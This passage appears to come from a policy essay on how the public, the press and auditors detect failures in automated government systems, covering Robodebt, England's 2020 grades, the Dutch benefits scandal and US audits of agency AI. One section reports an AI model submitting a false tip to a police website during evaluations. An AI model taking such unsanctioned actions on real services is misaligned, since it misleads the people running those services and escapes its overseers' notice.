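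Premise 3 therefore has to separate the harm from the misconduct behind it. Claimants could see that a debt was false, but not that lawyers had advised against the method or that officials were misleading the Ombudsman. Because the misconduct stayed hidden, ministers could treat complaints about an unlawful scheme as complaints about a badly designed website.

### England's exam grades: reversed in four days

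In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. For A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected teachers to grade generously, so it built a statistical model to predict the spread of grades at each school, mainly from the school's past results and its pupils' earlier exam scores. It then gave out those grades in rank order.

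Suppose Ofqual's model predicted two A grades in a chemistry class of 20. The pupil ranked third would get a B, however good her work had been that year and even if her teachers were certain she deserved an A. In very small classes Ofqual used the teachers' grades instead, which helped private schools because they had more such classes.

When pupils got their results on Thursday 13 August, nearly 40% of the grades were lower than their teachers' assessments. Pupils protested outside the education department over the weekend, and on Monday 17 August the government abandoned the model and let pupils keep the higher of the model's grade and their teachers' assessment.

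Robodebt and the English exam grades both affected hundreds of thousands of people, so the size of the harm does not explain the difference between them. The English pupils all got their results on the same morning, while the Robodebt letters went out over several years. Pupils also knew what their teachers had predicted and could compare grades with classmates, whereas the Robodebt letters did not explain the sum. The pupils came from every kind of family and every constituency, so Conservative MPs heard from their own voters. Australian ministers could portray the people complaining as welfare cheats, but nobody could plausibly blame pupils for grades set by a formula.

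England's pupils had other advantages too. Scotland had scrapped a similar system on 11 August, so reporters knew what to look for. University places would soon fill up, so the decision was urgent, and the government could replace the results with teachers' grades it already had on file. These advantages make it hard to tell how much the pupils' ability to compare results sped up the government's reversal.

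The speed of the reversal is weak evidence of which scheme was worse. Courts had not ruled Ofqual's model unlawful, and the teachers' grades caused a large jump in top marks that was arguably unfair to pupils in other years. The unlawful scheme continued for almost three years after the public noticed it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A third case tests whether failures last longer when the victims are scattered and distrusted. For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters when they claimed childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to choose which claims to check, and one input was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. Officials then applied the rules on an all-or-nothing basis, so a mother who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove she had paid €300 of her own share might have to repay all of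 it.

Parents felt the loss at once but couldn't see why the authority had selected them. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought for some of them from 2014. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and one of the authority's lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Little changed until reporters and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pursued the matter from 2018. A parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. In the March election, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats.

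The Dutch ombudsman, unlike the Australian one, published his criticism, but the scandal still went on for years. So Robodebt might have survived for some time even if officials had told the Australian Ombudsman the truth. In the Dutch case, Omtzigt was an exception to the pattern of politicians raising only the alarms that hurt their opponents, because his own party was in the governing coalition.

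The five features of a noticeable failure separate the three cases fairly well.

| Feature | Robodebt | England's A-level grades | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Letters went out over several years | Everyone got results on one morning | Demands went out over more than a decade |
| Personal | Debts, often of thousands of dollars | Lost university places | Debts, often of tens of thousands of euros |
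| Visible | To the press within three months, but the legal advice stayed secret | To every school at once | Hardly, until the press took it up in 2018 |
| Attributable | Partly, because ministers blamed recipients | Yes, to Ofqual and the education secretary | Partly, because officials treated parents as fraudsters |
| Taken up by rivals | Half-heartedly until July 2019 | Within days, and by government MPs too | By a few persistent MPs |
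| Time from public notice to reversal | About three years | Four days | One to two years |

All three failures were personal, so that feature cannot explain why some lasted much longer than others. Three cases are too few to show which of the other features mattered most, especially since the English case had nearly all of them.

### These systems were not modern AI

Robodebt followed fixed rules. Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner who did a technical study for the commission, found that it used no artificial intelligence and called it a "relatively basic" automated system, InDaily reports. Ofqual used a statistical model, and the Dutch risk model learned from past cases but was far simpler than a language model.

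The effect of removing staff is the main part of this case that carries over to AI. Human Services had investigated about 20,000 cases a year by hand, and in 2016–17 it expected to open about 783,000, nearly 40 times as many. It could open that many because claimants now had to find the evidence, and mistakes that a compliance officer would once have corrected with a phone call became debts. An agency that uses a language model to screen claims could shift the work to claimants for the same reason. Officials would also have the same incentives to protect a scheme that ministers have announced, whatever software it used.

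Modern AI could make such a failure harder to prove. Robodebt made the same mistake every time, so a lawyer could explain it in a sentence, and Amato's case in effect settled hundreds of thousands of others. A language model that reads each claimant's file separately may make a different mistake in each one. The agency could then correct each one as an isolated error when someone complains, and a court ruling on one file might not help with the next. On the other hand, claimants can now ask a chatbot to check a government letter, though this would help most when the letter explains how the agency calculated the amount, which Centrelink's debt notices did not do.

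### The arithmetic of being found out

The number of victims matters a great deal for detection. The calculation for leaks by Transportation Department staff works for victims too. If a fault affects *n* people and each has a probability *p* of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Robodebt gives a rough idea of how small *p* can be. Human Services sent debt notices under the online system to 126,571 people in 2016. From November 2016 to January 2017, the Ombudsman received 241 complaints about these debts, or about one for every 525 people. The dates don't match exactly, many people complained elsewhere, and the count had risen to 331 by the end of March, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Answers to Written Questions on Notice* (2017). Complaints also don't necessarily expose the problem, since Glenn had hundreds of them and still called the debts accurate.

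| Chance that each person exposes the fault | 50 people affected | 400,000 people affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| 0.19%, the Robodebt complaint rate | 9% | Almost 100% |
| 0.001%, or one in 100,000 | 0.05% | 98% |
| 0, because no victim can perceive the harm | 0 | 0 |

A fault that affects 400,000 people will almost certainly be discovered, even if nearly all of them are too confused, ashamed or busy to do anything. At the Robodebt complaint rate, a fault would have to affect about 1,600 people to have a 95% chance of being discovered. If a small council uses a faulty scoring tool on 50 families, the fault will probably stay hidden, though it does each family as much damage.

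Victims do not act independently. Once newspapers had described a few false debts, other people who had assumed the mistake was their own had reason to check. One exposure therefore makes the next more likely. But if an agency sends everyone the same convincing letter, they may all believe it, and having more recipients then does little to make a complaint more likely.

Oversight also requires more than detecting a problem. People must trace its source, hold the public's attention and get it corrected. If detection were certain and each of the other three steps had an even chance of succeeding, the chance of a correction would be one in eight. Robodebt had so many victims that detection was almost certain, but they still had to wait three years for a correction.

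The bottom row of the table describes a different problem, in which people can't tell that they were harmed. Suppose 400,000 people apply for housing assistance, and a new scoring model wrongly cuts the share who get it from 30% to 27%. The model has denied assistance to 12,000 people who should have received it, but none of the 292,000 people refused can tell whether they are among them. Even a thousand times as many applicants would not expose the error, because no applicant would have anything to report. Someone with access to all the decisions and the job of checking them could notice the drop in an afternoon.

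### A false tip in Philadelphia

People who receive an AI system's output sometimes have no reason to suspect a problem. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The police had not deployed the model, and it was not performing any government function. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

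The false tip that Anthropic's Claude sent to the police was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The company, not the police, traced the tip to the model. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). They could see the text of the tip but not what had produced it, so they could learn that an AI had sent it only if the company checked its own records and told them.

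## How well the press can inform an inattentive public

According to Premise 4, oversight falls to intermediaries when the public doesn't notice a problem. The press is the intermediary that speaks most directly to voters. Its two jobs are to find faults that nobody outside government knows about and to deliver the news to people who weren't looking for it.

Uncovering a problem and telling the public about it are separate jobs, and the press can succeed at one without the other. ProPublica found out about the Transportation Department's plan to write rules with AI, but a voter who missed the story knows no more than before. Robodebt's victims learned of the false debts from their letters, and reporters then made the debts national news. Four research projects have measured what happens when news does or doesn't reach people, and at first sight their results conflict.

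### Newspapers that fit a district

Comparing people who read the news with people who don't reveals little about the effect of the press, because people who care about politics read more and would know more anyway. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2008) avoids this problem by using the mismatch between congressional districts and the areas in and around cities where American newspapers sell. A paper writes more about a member of the House of Representatives if many of its readers live in that member's district, so some members get far more local coverage than others for reasons unrelated to their work.

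Snyder and Strömberg call the fit "congruence". To calculate it for a county, they take each newspaper sold there, multiply two numbers and add up the results:

the paper's share of sales in the county × the share of the paper's readers who live in the district

Suppose paper A makes 60% of the sales in a county and has 90% of its readers in the county's district. Paper B makes the other 40% and has 10% of its readers there. Congruence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If a new map moves the county into a district with only 10% of paper A's readers and 20% of paper B's, congruence falls to 0.14, even if nobody in the county changes newspapers.

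Snyder and Strömberg counted articles in 161 newspapers between 1991 and 2002. A typical paper ran about 100 articles a year on a representative, and about 50 more if all its readers lived in the representative's district than if none did. Voters learned from the extra coverage. In national surveys, 31% of people could name a House candidate in their district, and going from the lowest to the highest overlap between newspapers' readers and the district raised that chance by about 28 percentage points. That is roughly the effect of going from a grade-school education to some college.

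With full congruence, a representative also testified at about 1.5 more committee hearings per two-year Congress (the average was 3.8). The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' voting records was about a quarter smaller, and federal spending per person was about 10% higher.

The results for voters held when Snyder and Strömberg compared people within the same electoral race, and when they looked only at counties that redistricting had moved to another district. Congruence also made no difference to whether people could name a senator or say which party controlled the House, as one would expect if it affects only coverage of the local representative. The spending result was less robust, shrinking to between 3% and 5% when they relied on redistricting alone, perhaps because Congress commits much of the money years ahead.

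This is strong evidence that local papers inform voters and that politicians respond, but the response is not quite oversight, because representatives often testify to ask for something. Jack Brooks of Texas testified 14 times in 1994, eight of them before the committee that allocates spending, and in one of these appearances he asked for money for public works in his district. A member who works hard to get such money may have no interest in how a housing office scores its applicants.

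### An audit with and without a radio station

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing towns by lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about ten days to check how the town had spent federal money. In São Francisco do Conde, auditors found that the town had paid 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million. It later emerged that the contractor had given the mayor an apartment. The government posted a summary of each audit on the internet and sent it to the media.

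Because of the lottery, chance decided whether voters learned of an audit before or after the municipal elections of October 2004. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan compared the two groups in 373 towns whose mayors could run for a second term. Mayors whose audits came out before the election were 3.6 percentage points less likely to win, according to *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations*, a summary by EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on governance. That difference is too small to distinguish from no effect.

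The average combines positive and negative effects. Ferraz and Finan counted the corrupt practices reported in each audit, such as rigged contracts, and checked whether each town had its own AM radio station. The table shows how much an audit before the election changed a mayor's chance of winning.

| Audit result | No local station | One local station |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | −6 points | +17 points |
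| Three corrupt practices | −4 points | −16 points |

Where a station could broadcast the findings, voters punished corrupt mayors and rewarded honest ones, whom they had apparently suspected of being worse than they were. The figures for towns without a station are small enough to be due to chance.

The lottery did not decide which towns had a radio station, so towns with one might differ in some other way that matters. The result held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for population density, literacy, income and inequality, though the estimates are imprecise. Brazil's compulsory voting probably adds to the effect, since people who ignore politics still have to vote, and a radio report may be all they have heard about the mayor.

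Auditors had already found the fault in these towns, but how well their findings reached voters varied. In a town without a station, the findings were on a government website and barely changed the mayor's chances of re-election. Politicians also spread the findings. In Viçosa, a small town in the state of Alagoas, the challenger publicised the audit with pamphlets and a large screen downtown, and won by 200 votes.

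### When something else is on the news

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the United States sent no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, a similar storm in India had killed 250 people. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

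*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, by Eisensee and Strömberg, tests whether news coverage affects US relief, using about 5,000 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The US television networks covered about 10% of them, and the US government's disaster office sent relief to about 20%. Worse disasters attract both more coverage and more aid, so a simple correlation would not show that coverage leads to relief. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used events that take up airtime but have nothing to do with the victims' needs, such as the Olympic Games. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 percentage points less likely to receive relief.

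Most disasters would have had the same response with or without news coverage. For borderline newsworthy disasters, however, coverage raised the chance of relief by roughly 70 percentage points, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

The networks also preferred some kinds of disaster. For every person killed by a volcano, a drought would have to kill 40,000 to have the same chance of coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries, with earthquakes, accidents and wildfires getting more attention than floods and droughts.

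This is the best evidence so far that a failure is easier to notice when it is sudden. Achen and Bartels found that American voters punished presidents for droughts, but those voters were living through the droughts. People who rely on the news to learn of slow harms to others probably won't hear about them. A benefits system whose decisions get slightly worse every month is much more like a drought than a volcano.

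More encouragingly, Eisensee and Strömberg found that the networks were more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type, on another continent, in the previous three days. If editors treat government software the same way, covering one scandal could make them more likely to cover the next. This is some evidence against Bennett's argument that frequent alarms wear out the public, but it concerns editors, and viewers may tire sooner.

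### Telling voters directly

If delivery is the weak point, a charity or public body could give voters the facts directly. Metaketa I, a set of coordinated trials, tested this. Seven research teams agreed in advance on a common question, similar measurements and a way of pooling their results, which made it hard to publish only the successes. The trial in India fell through, but the other six went ahead, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico.

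*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) pools results from experiments covering 24,007 voters. In the two months before an election, research teams gave randomly chosen voters accurate, non-partisan information about the incumbent through leaflets, text messages or videos. In Brazil, the information concerned irregularities in municipal spending. Compared with similar people who got no information, support for the incumbent was 0.6 points higher among people who got better news than they expected and 0.4 points higher among those who got worse news than they expected. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

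Voters' earlier beliefs about their politicians had almost no relation to the politicians' actual records (a correlation of 0.05), so the voters had something to learn. But on average, the information did not change their view of how honest or hard-working a politician was, so it had little chance of changing their votes.

### How these results fit together

The findings may conflict partly because the effects are small. Each extra corrupt practice in a Brazilian audit cut the mayor's margin of victory by 3.4 points, which in a two-candidate race means that fewer than 2 voters in 100 switched sides. The Metaketa trials could reliably detect only changes of about 5 voters in 100, and their results for bad news are compatible with a loss of up to 2.8 points. A mayor could still lose a close election because of a shift that these trials would have missed.

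The method of delivery probably matters too. Someone who gets a text message about the mayor's accounts doesn't know whether anybody else got one. A radio report reaches the whole town at once, so neighbours can discuss it, the station can repeat it and a challenger can campaign on it. Three of the Metaketa teams also gave out information in public. Their pooled results showed a large effect for good news, mostly from one trial, and none for bad news. This suggests that public delivery can help, but bad news matters more for oversight.

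The other two studies measured whether politicians and officials behave better when they expect coverage, which the trials could not test by giving voters a leaflet two months before an election. House members have years to learn that the local paper watches them, and they may change their behaviour long before an election. Disaster officials don't face voters at all.

All four results are consistent with the view that news affects government when it is public and repeated, and when politicians expect it or use it against each other, while facts that arrive once and privately do very little. The Metaketa results suggest that if a state texted every resident that software now scores housing applications, hardly anyone would vote differently, even if the text included the software's error rate.

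### Fewer reporters and fewer listeners

Newspapers accounted for much of the effect in the study. Snyder and Strömberg also measured how well television markets fit congressional districts, and found that the fit made no difference to whether people could name a candidate. But in December 2025, 65% of Americans got local news at least sometimes from a local TV station and 36% from a local daily paper, according to Pew Research Center's *Local News Fact Sheet*.

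The share of adults who follow local news very closely fell from 37% in 2016 to 31% in 2018 and 21% in late 2025. White and better-educated people scored higher on the civics quizzes, but Black adults were more likely than white adults to follow local news very closely (34% against 20%), and people with no more than a high-school education were slightly more likely to do so than college graduates (25% against 20%). A local story about a benefits office might therefore reach the people it concerns better than their quiz scores suggest, if a local outlet exists to run it.

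There is often no local news outlet to inform the public. The figures below come from Medill's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025), an annual count by Northwestern University's journalism school, as Fortune (2025) reported them.

| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 7,325 | 4,490 |
| Newspaper jobs | 365,460 | 91,550 |
| Share of journalists who work at newspapers | 71% | 29% |

Newspaper jobs have disappeared faster than newspapers, so the average paper's staff has shrunk from about 50 to about 20, including the people who sell advertisements and run the presses. In one year, 136 papers closed, most of them small and independent, according to a summary from Claremont McKenna College. About half of U.S. counties, 1,524 in all, have only one news source left. Digital-only local sites are multiplying and many do well, but some 50 million Americans still have little or no access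 to local news, up from about 37 million twenty years ago.

Most people haven't noticed that local news is in financial trouble. In August 2025, 57% thought their local news outlets were doing at least somewhat well financially, and only 12% had paid for any local news in the past year. Half of those who hadn't paid said the main reason was that they could find plenty for free. The share who get local news at least sometimes from local agencies or officials, one such free source, rose from 30% in 2018 to 40% in 2025. A council newsletter can be useful, but it is unlikely to report that the council's software is faulty.

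Six in ten adults told Pew Research Center that they had cut back on news overall at some point, and two-thirds said they had stopped getting news from a particular source.

### Whom people believe

How well the press can inform people also depends on whether they believe what they hear. AP-NORC and USAFacts, a non-profit that publishes government data, surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August 2026 (AP-NORC, 2026). Only 44% trusted information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount. The share who trusted federal information about health care a great deal or quite a bit had fallen from 26% in 2024 to 16%.

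The share with at least moderate trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. The presidency had changed hands in between, so people seem to judge an agency's information largely by who runs the government. Some distrust is healthy in people overseeing a government, but distrust that depends on party doesn't separate good information from bad. If an agency denies a report that its software wrongly cut people's benefits, supporters of the president will tend to believe the denial and opponents will tend to believe the report, whichever is true. Only 37% of adults said it was easy to know whether information is true.

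Many people now put their questions to AI. Daily use of chatbots rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, and use of AI search results from 7% to 15%. But 49% of people had little or no confidence that the answers were reliable and factual. More people thought AI would make it harder to know what information about the government is true (34%) than thought it would make it easier (22%), although 46% said it would make complicated information easier to understand.

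These figures measure confidence, which may not match the accuracy of the answers. In one of AlgorithmWatch's small tests, changing the politician's name reversed a chatbot's answer. The tests are a reason for some caution, but they are weak evidence about everyday news questions.

Even a perfectly accurate chatbot would do only part of the press's work. In December 2025, a chatbot searching published sources could not have told anyone about the demonstration at the Transportation Department, because no reporter had yet written about it. A chatbot could do more for someone who already has a problem. A person who asked about a strange debt letter could learn that hundreds of others had received one, which Robodebt's first victims had to discover through a campaign website. But that works only if someone is still collecting and publishing such stories, and readers who get their answers from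 a chatbot have less reason to visit or pay the outlets that publish them.

### What reporting on government AI takes

The fault in São Francisco do Conde was easy to understand, because anyone can see that 5 million is more than 1 million. It would be harder to report on a scoring model that turns down slightly more housing applicants than it should. A reporter would first need documents showing that the model exists and what it is for, then the decisions themselves and enough statistics to tell a fault from a change in who applied. She would probably also need somebody inside the office to explain what the documents leave out.

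The disclosures about government AI so far have come from specialist outlets. ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, had inside sources. New Scientist, a science magazine, used a freedom-of-information request. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, had the technical skill to test chatbots itself. Government Executive writes for the people who run federal agencies, so it covers the panels and conferences where officials discuss their systems openly.

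A local paper would struggle to do the same. If one of its five reporters spends three months on the housing office's software, that uses 5% of the paper's reporting time for the year and may not produce a story. Snyder and Strömberg's results also suggest that the paper would have little reason to try. Papers write about a politician in proportion to how many of their readers he represents, and few readers have ever dealt with a housing office. AI could shorten the work by searching thousands of pages of records in minutes, but reporters would still have to persuade nervous officials to talk.

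### Whether a few specialist newsrooms are enough

One reply is that the public doesn't need to read about faults in government software, because a handful of specialist newsrooms could find them and legislators, lawyers and judges could act on the findings. A claimant's lawyer needs only one reliable article to know which documents to demand. The Dutch childcare scandal moved forward when reporters and two persistent members of parliament pursued it. ProPublica's story on the Transportation Department gave an advocacy group the information it needed.

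Eisensee and Strömberg's work gives this reply some support. They list four ways in which news could have led officials to send relief, and not all require the public to act. Viewers might lobby for relief, or the coverage might make them care more about the disaster. But politicians might also act because relief brings good publicity, or because they take the coverage as a sign that the public cares. Eisensee and Strömberg couldn't tell which of these applied.

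Even the last two depend on a large audience, though. An ambassador who sees a storm on the evening news can assume that millions of voters saw it too, but can't assume that about an article in a specialist newsletter with 5,000 readers. House members in Snyder and Strömberg's study did more for their districts when their own voters were reading about them, and those voters would not be reading the newsletter. The reply is therefore more convincing for courts, since a judge has to decide a case whether or not anyone has heard of it.

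In almost three years of national coverage of Robodebt, reporters did not uncover the legal advice against the scheme. A newsroom may therefore detect a fault without being able to trace it to a decision.

The government also uses too many AI systems for the press to investigate them all. If ten specialist newsrooms each investigated ten federal uses of AI a year, they would need 36 years to cover the 3,611 in the 2025 inventory. The 445 high-impact ones would take about four and a half years, by which time agencies would have replaced many of them. Newsrooms follow tips rather than choosing at random, so they are far more efficient when officials or victims complain, but of little use when nobody does.

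These newsrooms also watch national governments much more closely than local ones. If a county with one weekly paper buys a faulty tool for scoring benefit claims, a reporter in Washington is unlikely to hear of it, and the weekly may have nobody who can check the tool.

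## Auditors, inspectors and public registers of AI systems

Reporters mostly learn of faults from complaints or leaks, so they will probably miss those that nobody reports. Auditors can inspect systems routinely, whether or not anyone has complained, which McCubbins and Schwartz called "police-patrol oversight". Auditors could therefore find faults that victims cannot detect, such as a housing model's wrongful refusals.

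Good studies show that audits can change how officials behave without much help from voters, which counts against Premise 5. But those audits covered roads and public contracts. Auditors who examined government AI and data systems in 2026 often found that nobody had kept the records they needed, or that agencies would not hand them over.

### What audits achieved in Indonesia and Brazil

*Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, describes an experiment he ran in 2003 and 2004 in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with government money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before building began, officials in randomly chosen villages learned that auditors would certainly come.

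To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. Olken's team also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. They then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. About 28% of the reported spending was missing in villages with the usual small chance of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages that expected to be audited for certain.

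Olken also tested oversight by the public. In some villages his team sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials account for the money, and in some of these it also handed out anonymous comment forms. More people came to the meetings, and less of the wage money disappeared. But losses on materials did not fall, and materials made up three-quarters of the cost, so the total loss hardly changed. A worker who is underpaid knows it and loses money personally, whereas the harm from a thin layer of gravel is spread across the village and comes years later. The comment forms reduced losses where schools distributed them, but not where neighbourhood heads did.

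Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing, and officials in the audited villages gave more of the jobs to their relatives. Auditors checking receipts would not necessarily object to such hiring.

Brazil chose towns for audit by lottery, and some came up more than once, so researchers could test whether an audit's effect lasts. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan compared towns that had been audited before with towns being audited for the first time. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action against the town's officials 20% more likely. Using a model of how mayors weigh their risks, they attributed most of the reduction to fear of legal action and other consequences besides losing votes.

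An 8% reduction is modest, and the explanation for it depends on the model. Still, both studies suggest that an inspector can improve government while most of the public is inattentive. But the inspectors in both countries had a big advantage because they could work out what a road should have cost. An auditor of an AI system needs something equivalent, such as a record of which decisions turned out to be right.

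### Auditing the tax agency's AI

US federal agencies have inspectors general, watchdogs who work inside the agency but report to both its head and Congress. The inspector general for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, published several reviews of the IRS's automated systems in 2026.

The May review covered the AI models that help choose which tax returns to examine. A high percentage of the examinations ended with no change to the tax owed, according to Don't Mess With Taxes, a tax blog. The inspector general suggested using the results of past examinations to improve the models. This is close to Olken's situation, since every examination produces a result that auditors can compare with the model's choice. But the results cover only the returns that the IRS examined, so if a model overlooks a type of tax evasion, the returns it does not select never produce a result that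 would reveal this.

In June the inspector general recommended that the IRS develop a way to measure the accuracy of its chat applications that answer questions about tax collection, as Glover reported in *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (2026). Wrong answers could lead people to file incorrect returns, according to Cohn's *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (2026). Taxpayers who get a plausible wrong answer have no reason to complain, so the public can't do this checking for the agency.

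The September review examined how the IRS checks the data behind its high-impact AI. Staff told the inspector general that they did check it, but only one of the five cases reviewed had documents describing the tests (Bracken, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, 2026). Managers admitted that they had not made documentation a priority. Because of the missing documents, the inspector general could not tell whether the checks had been any good. The IRS agreed to standardise its checks and to finish its overdue impact assessments.

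The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also examined the IRS. According to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), the IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, compared with the 10 it had reported in August 2022. GAO found that even this internal list was incomplete, and that after staff cuts the IRS had too few skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools. By September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026).

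These audits worked to the extent that inspectors had access, found weaknesses and got promises to fix them, without needing a public outcry. But the auditors mostly checked whether the IRS had procedures and kept records, which is weak evidence of whether its AI treats taxpayers correctly.

### A fraud pilot missing from the list

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms, published its first inventory of AI uses in March 2026, two months late. That September its inspector general reported that the agency had no finished AI strategy and no policy on generative AI, and that its AI governance board had never met. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes another finding, about a project the inventory left out.

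In January 2026 the Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir, a data-analysis company, for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed the pilot met the federal definition of a high-impact use. SBA managers disagreed, although the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

The outcome of such an argument determines how much protection the borrowers get, because high-impact uses need extra testing and risk assessment. The federal definition of high-impact covers AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people. An agency can reply that an employee makes the final decision, as Froude accuses Homeland Security of doing.

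The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve its process for identifying high-impact uses. An inspector general can't order an agency to do anything, though, so it can't enforce that agreement unless Congress or the agency's head takes an interest.

### Can inspectors general still act independently?

On 24 January 2025, four days after his inauguration, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but did not reinstate anyone, partly because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again.

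The SBA's inspector general, Hannibal Ware, was one of those dismissed. Yet 20 months later his former office publicly contradicted SBA managers over the Palantir pilot, while the administration was expanding the agency's work with Palantir. This is good evidence that the dismissals did not silence the office.

Criticism of a missing strategy document is weaker evidence that the inspector general's office is as independent as before. Such criticism is safe, and a cautious inspector general might still avoid an audit that would embarrass the president. Outsiders can read the audits an office publishes but can't see the ones it decided not to start. Inspectors general also learned from the dismissals that a court may find their removal unlawful without reinstating them.

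### Eighteen months of asking about DOGE

The president can't dismiss the head of GAO, and GAO has audited a subject close to the White House. Between March 2025 and September 2026, it asked six agencies which computer systems they had opened to staff of the cost-cutting team DOGE, and whether those staff had followed security rules. The audit covered access to data, not AI, but anyone who wants to know what DOGE staff fed into an AI system would first have to know what data they could reach.

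GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) reports that four agencies said their DOGE teams could use more than 23 systems between them, some containing sensitive personal information. GAO could not determine how much access the teams had. The Education Department, for example, said two of its six DOGE staff could use its systems, but gave no details about their level of access.

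The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs answered none of GAO's questions. Other agencies gave reasons for withholding information, according to *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026). Three cited lawsuits or the nature of the information. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told GAO that its requests showed a "fundamental lack of understanding" of how the government manages its staff. The general counsel of NOAA, the weather and ocean agency, argued that GAO had no authority to carry out an audit for a "ranking member", the most senior minority-party member of a committee. In all, two agencies challenged GAO's authority, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). GAO replied that the law plainly gives it this power and that agencies had routinely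 provided such information in the past.

Leading Democrats on several committees had requested the DOGE audit. If NOAA's argument prevailed, GAO could audit an administration only at the request of the president's own party, at least while that party controlled Congress.

Other audits of DOGE went better. GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) found that one DOGE employee had been able to use three federal payment systems in early 2025, and that weak controls had led to a DOGE team member failing to secure information properly. Auditors with records can also clear people. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff had opened any of the systems they asked about. Even so, by September 2026 the Treasury bureau that runs the payment systems had carried out none of GAO's six recommendations.

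In August 2026, GAO reported that ten agencies had provided information late or not at all for a separate review of who had worked for DOGE. So the problem was common, and probably not caused by a few uncooperative lawyers.

GAO has little power to make agencies hand over records. When it sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for records of an energy task force, a judge dismissed the case. Apart from suing, it can publish the refusal and hope that Congress, reporters or voters react, so it depends on their attention when an agency resists. By the time GAO published its findings on the six agencies, the temporary organisation at the centre of DOGE had been closed for almost three months.

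The GAO audit was still more useful than the 2017 report on Robodebt by Australia's Ombudsman, who had been misled and whose report ministers could quote to defend the scheme. Because the American agencies refused openly, GAO could tell Congress that nobody had shown the data to be safe. Auditors do better to report that they could not see something than to give an opinion on the part they were shown.

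### Dutch auditors open the systems

The Netherlands Court of Audit has examined individual government algorithms more closely than most national audit offices have. In 2022 it published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, in which it assessed each one against a framework covering responsibility, data quality, privacy, security and ethics. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime is likely. Two organisations had hired outside companies to build and run their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what.

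The auditors chose the nine algorithms themselves, and nine is a small sample, so the three-in-nine result is weak evidence about government as a whole. The audit does show that an audit office can assess an algorithm's controls in detail if it has a framework and the agency gives it access.

In October 2024 the auditors published a broader survey, *Focus on AI in central government*. They asked 70 organisations what AI they used, and the organisations reported 433 systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these. For 35% of the systems already in use, they did not know whether the AI was performing as expected. Because the auditors relied on what organisations told them, the survey would miss systems that staff used without permission.

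The survey also allowed a rare check on how complete a public register was. The Dutch government has a website where organisations can publish the algorithms they use, but only about 5% of the 433 systems were on it. A citizen who relied on the register would not have known about the rest.

### How a register is supposed to work

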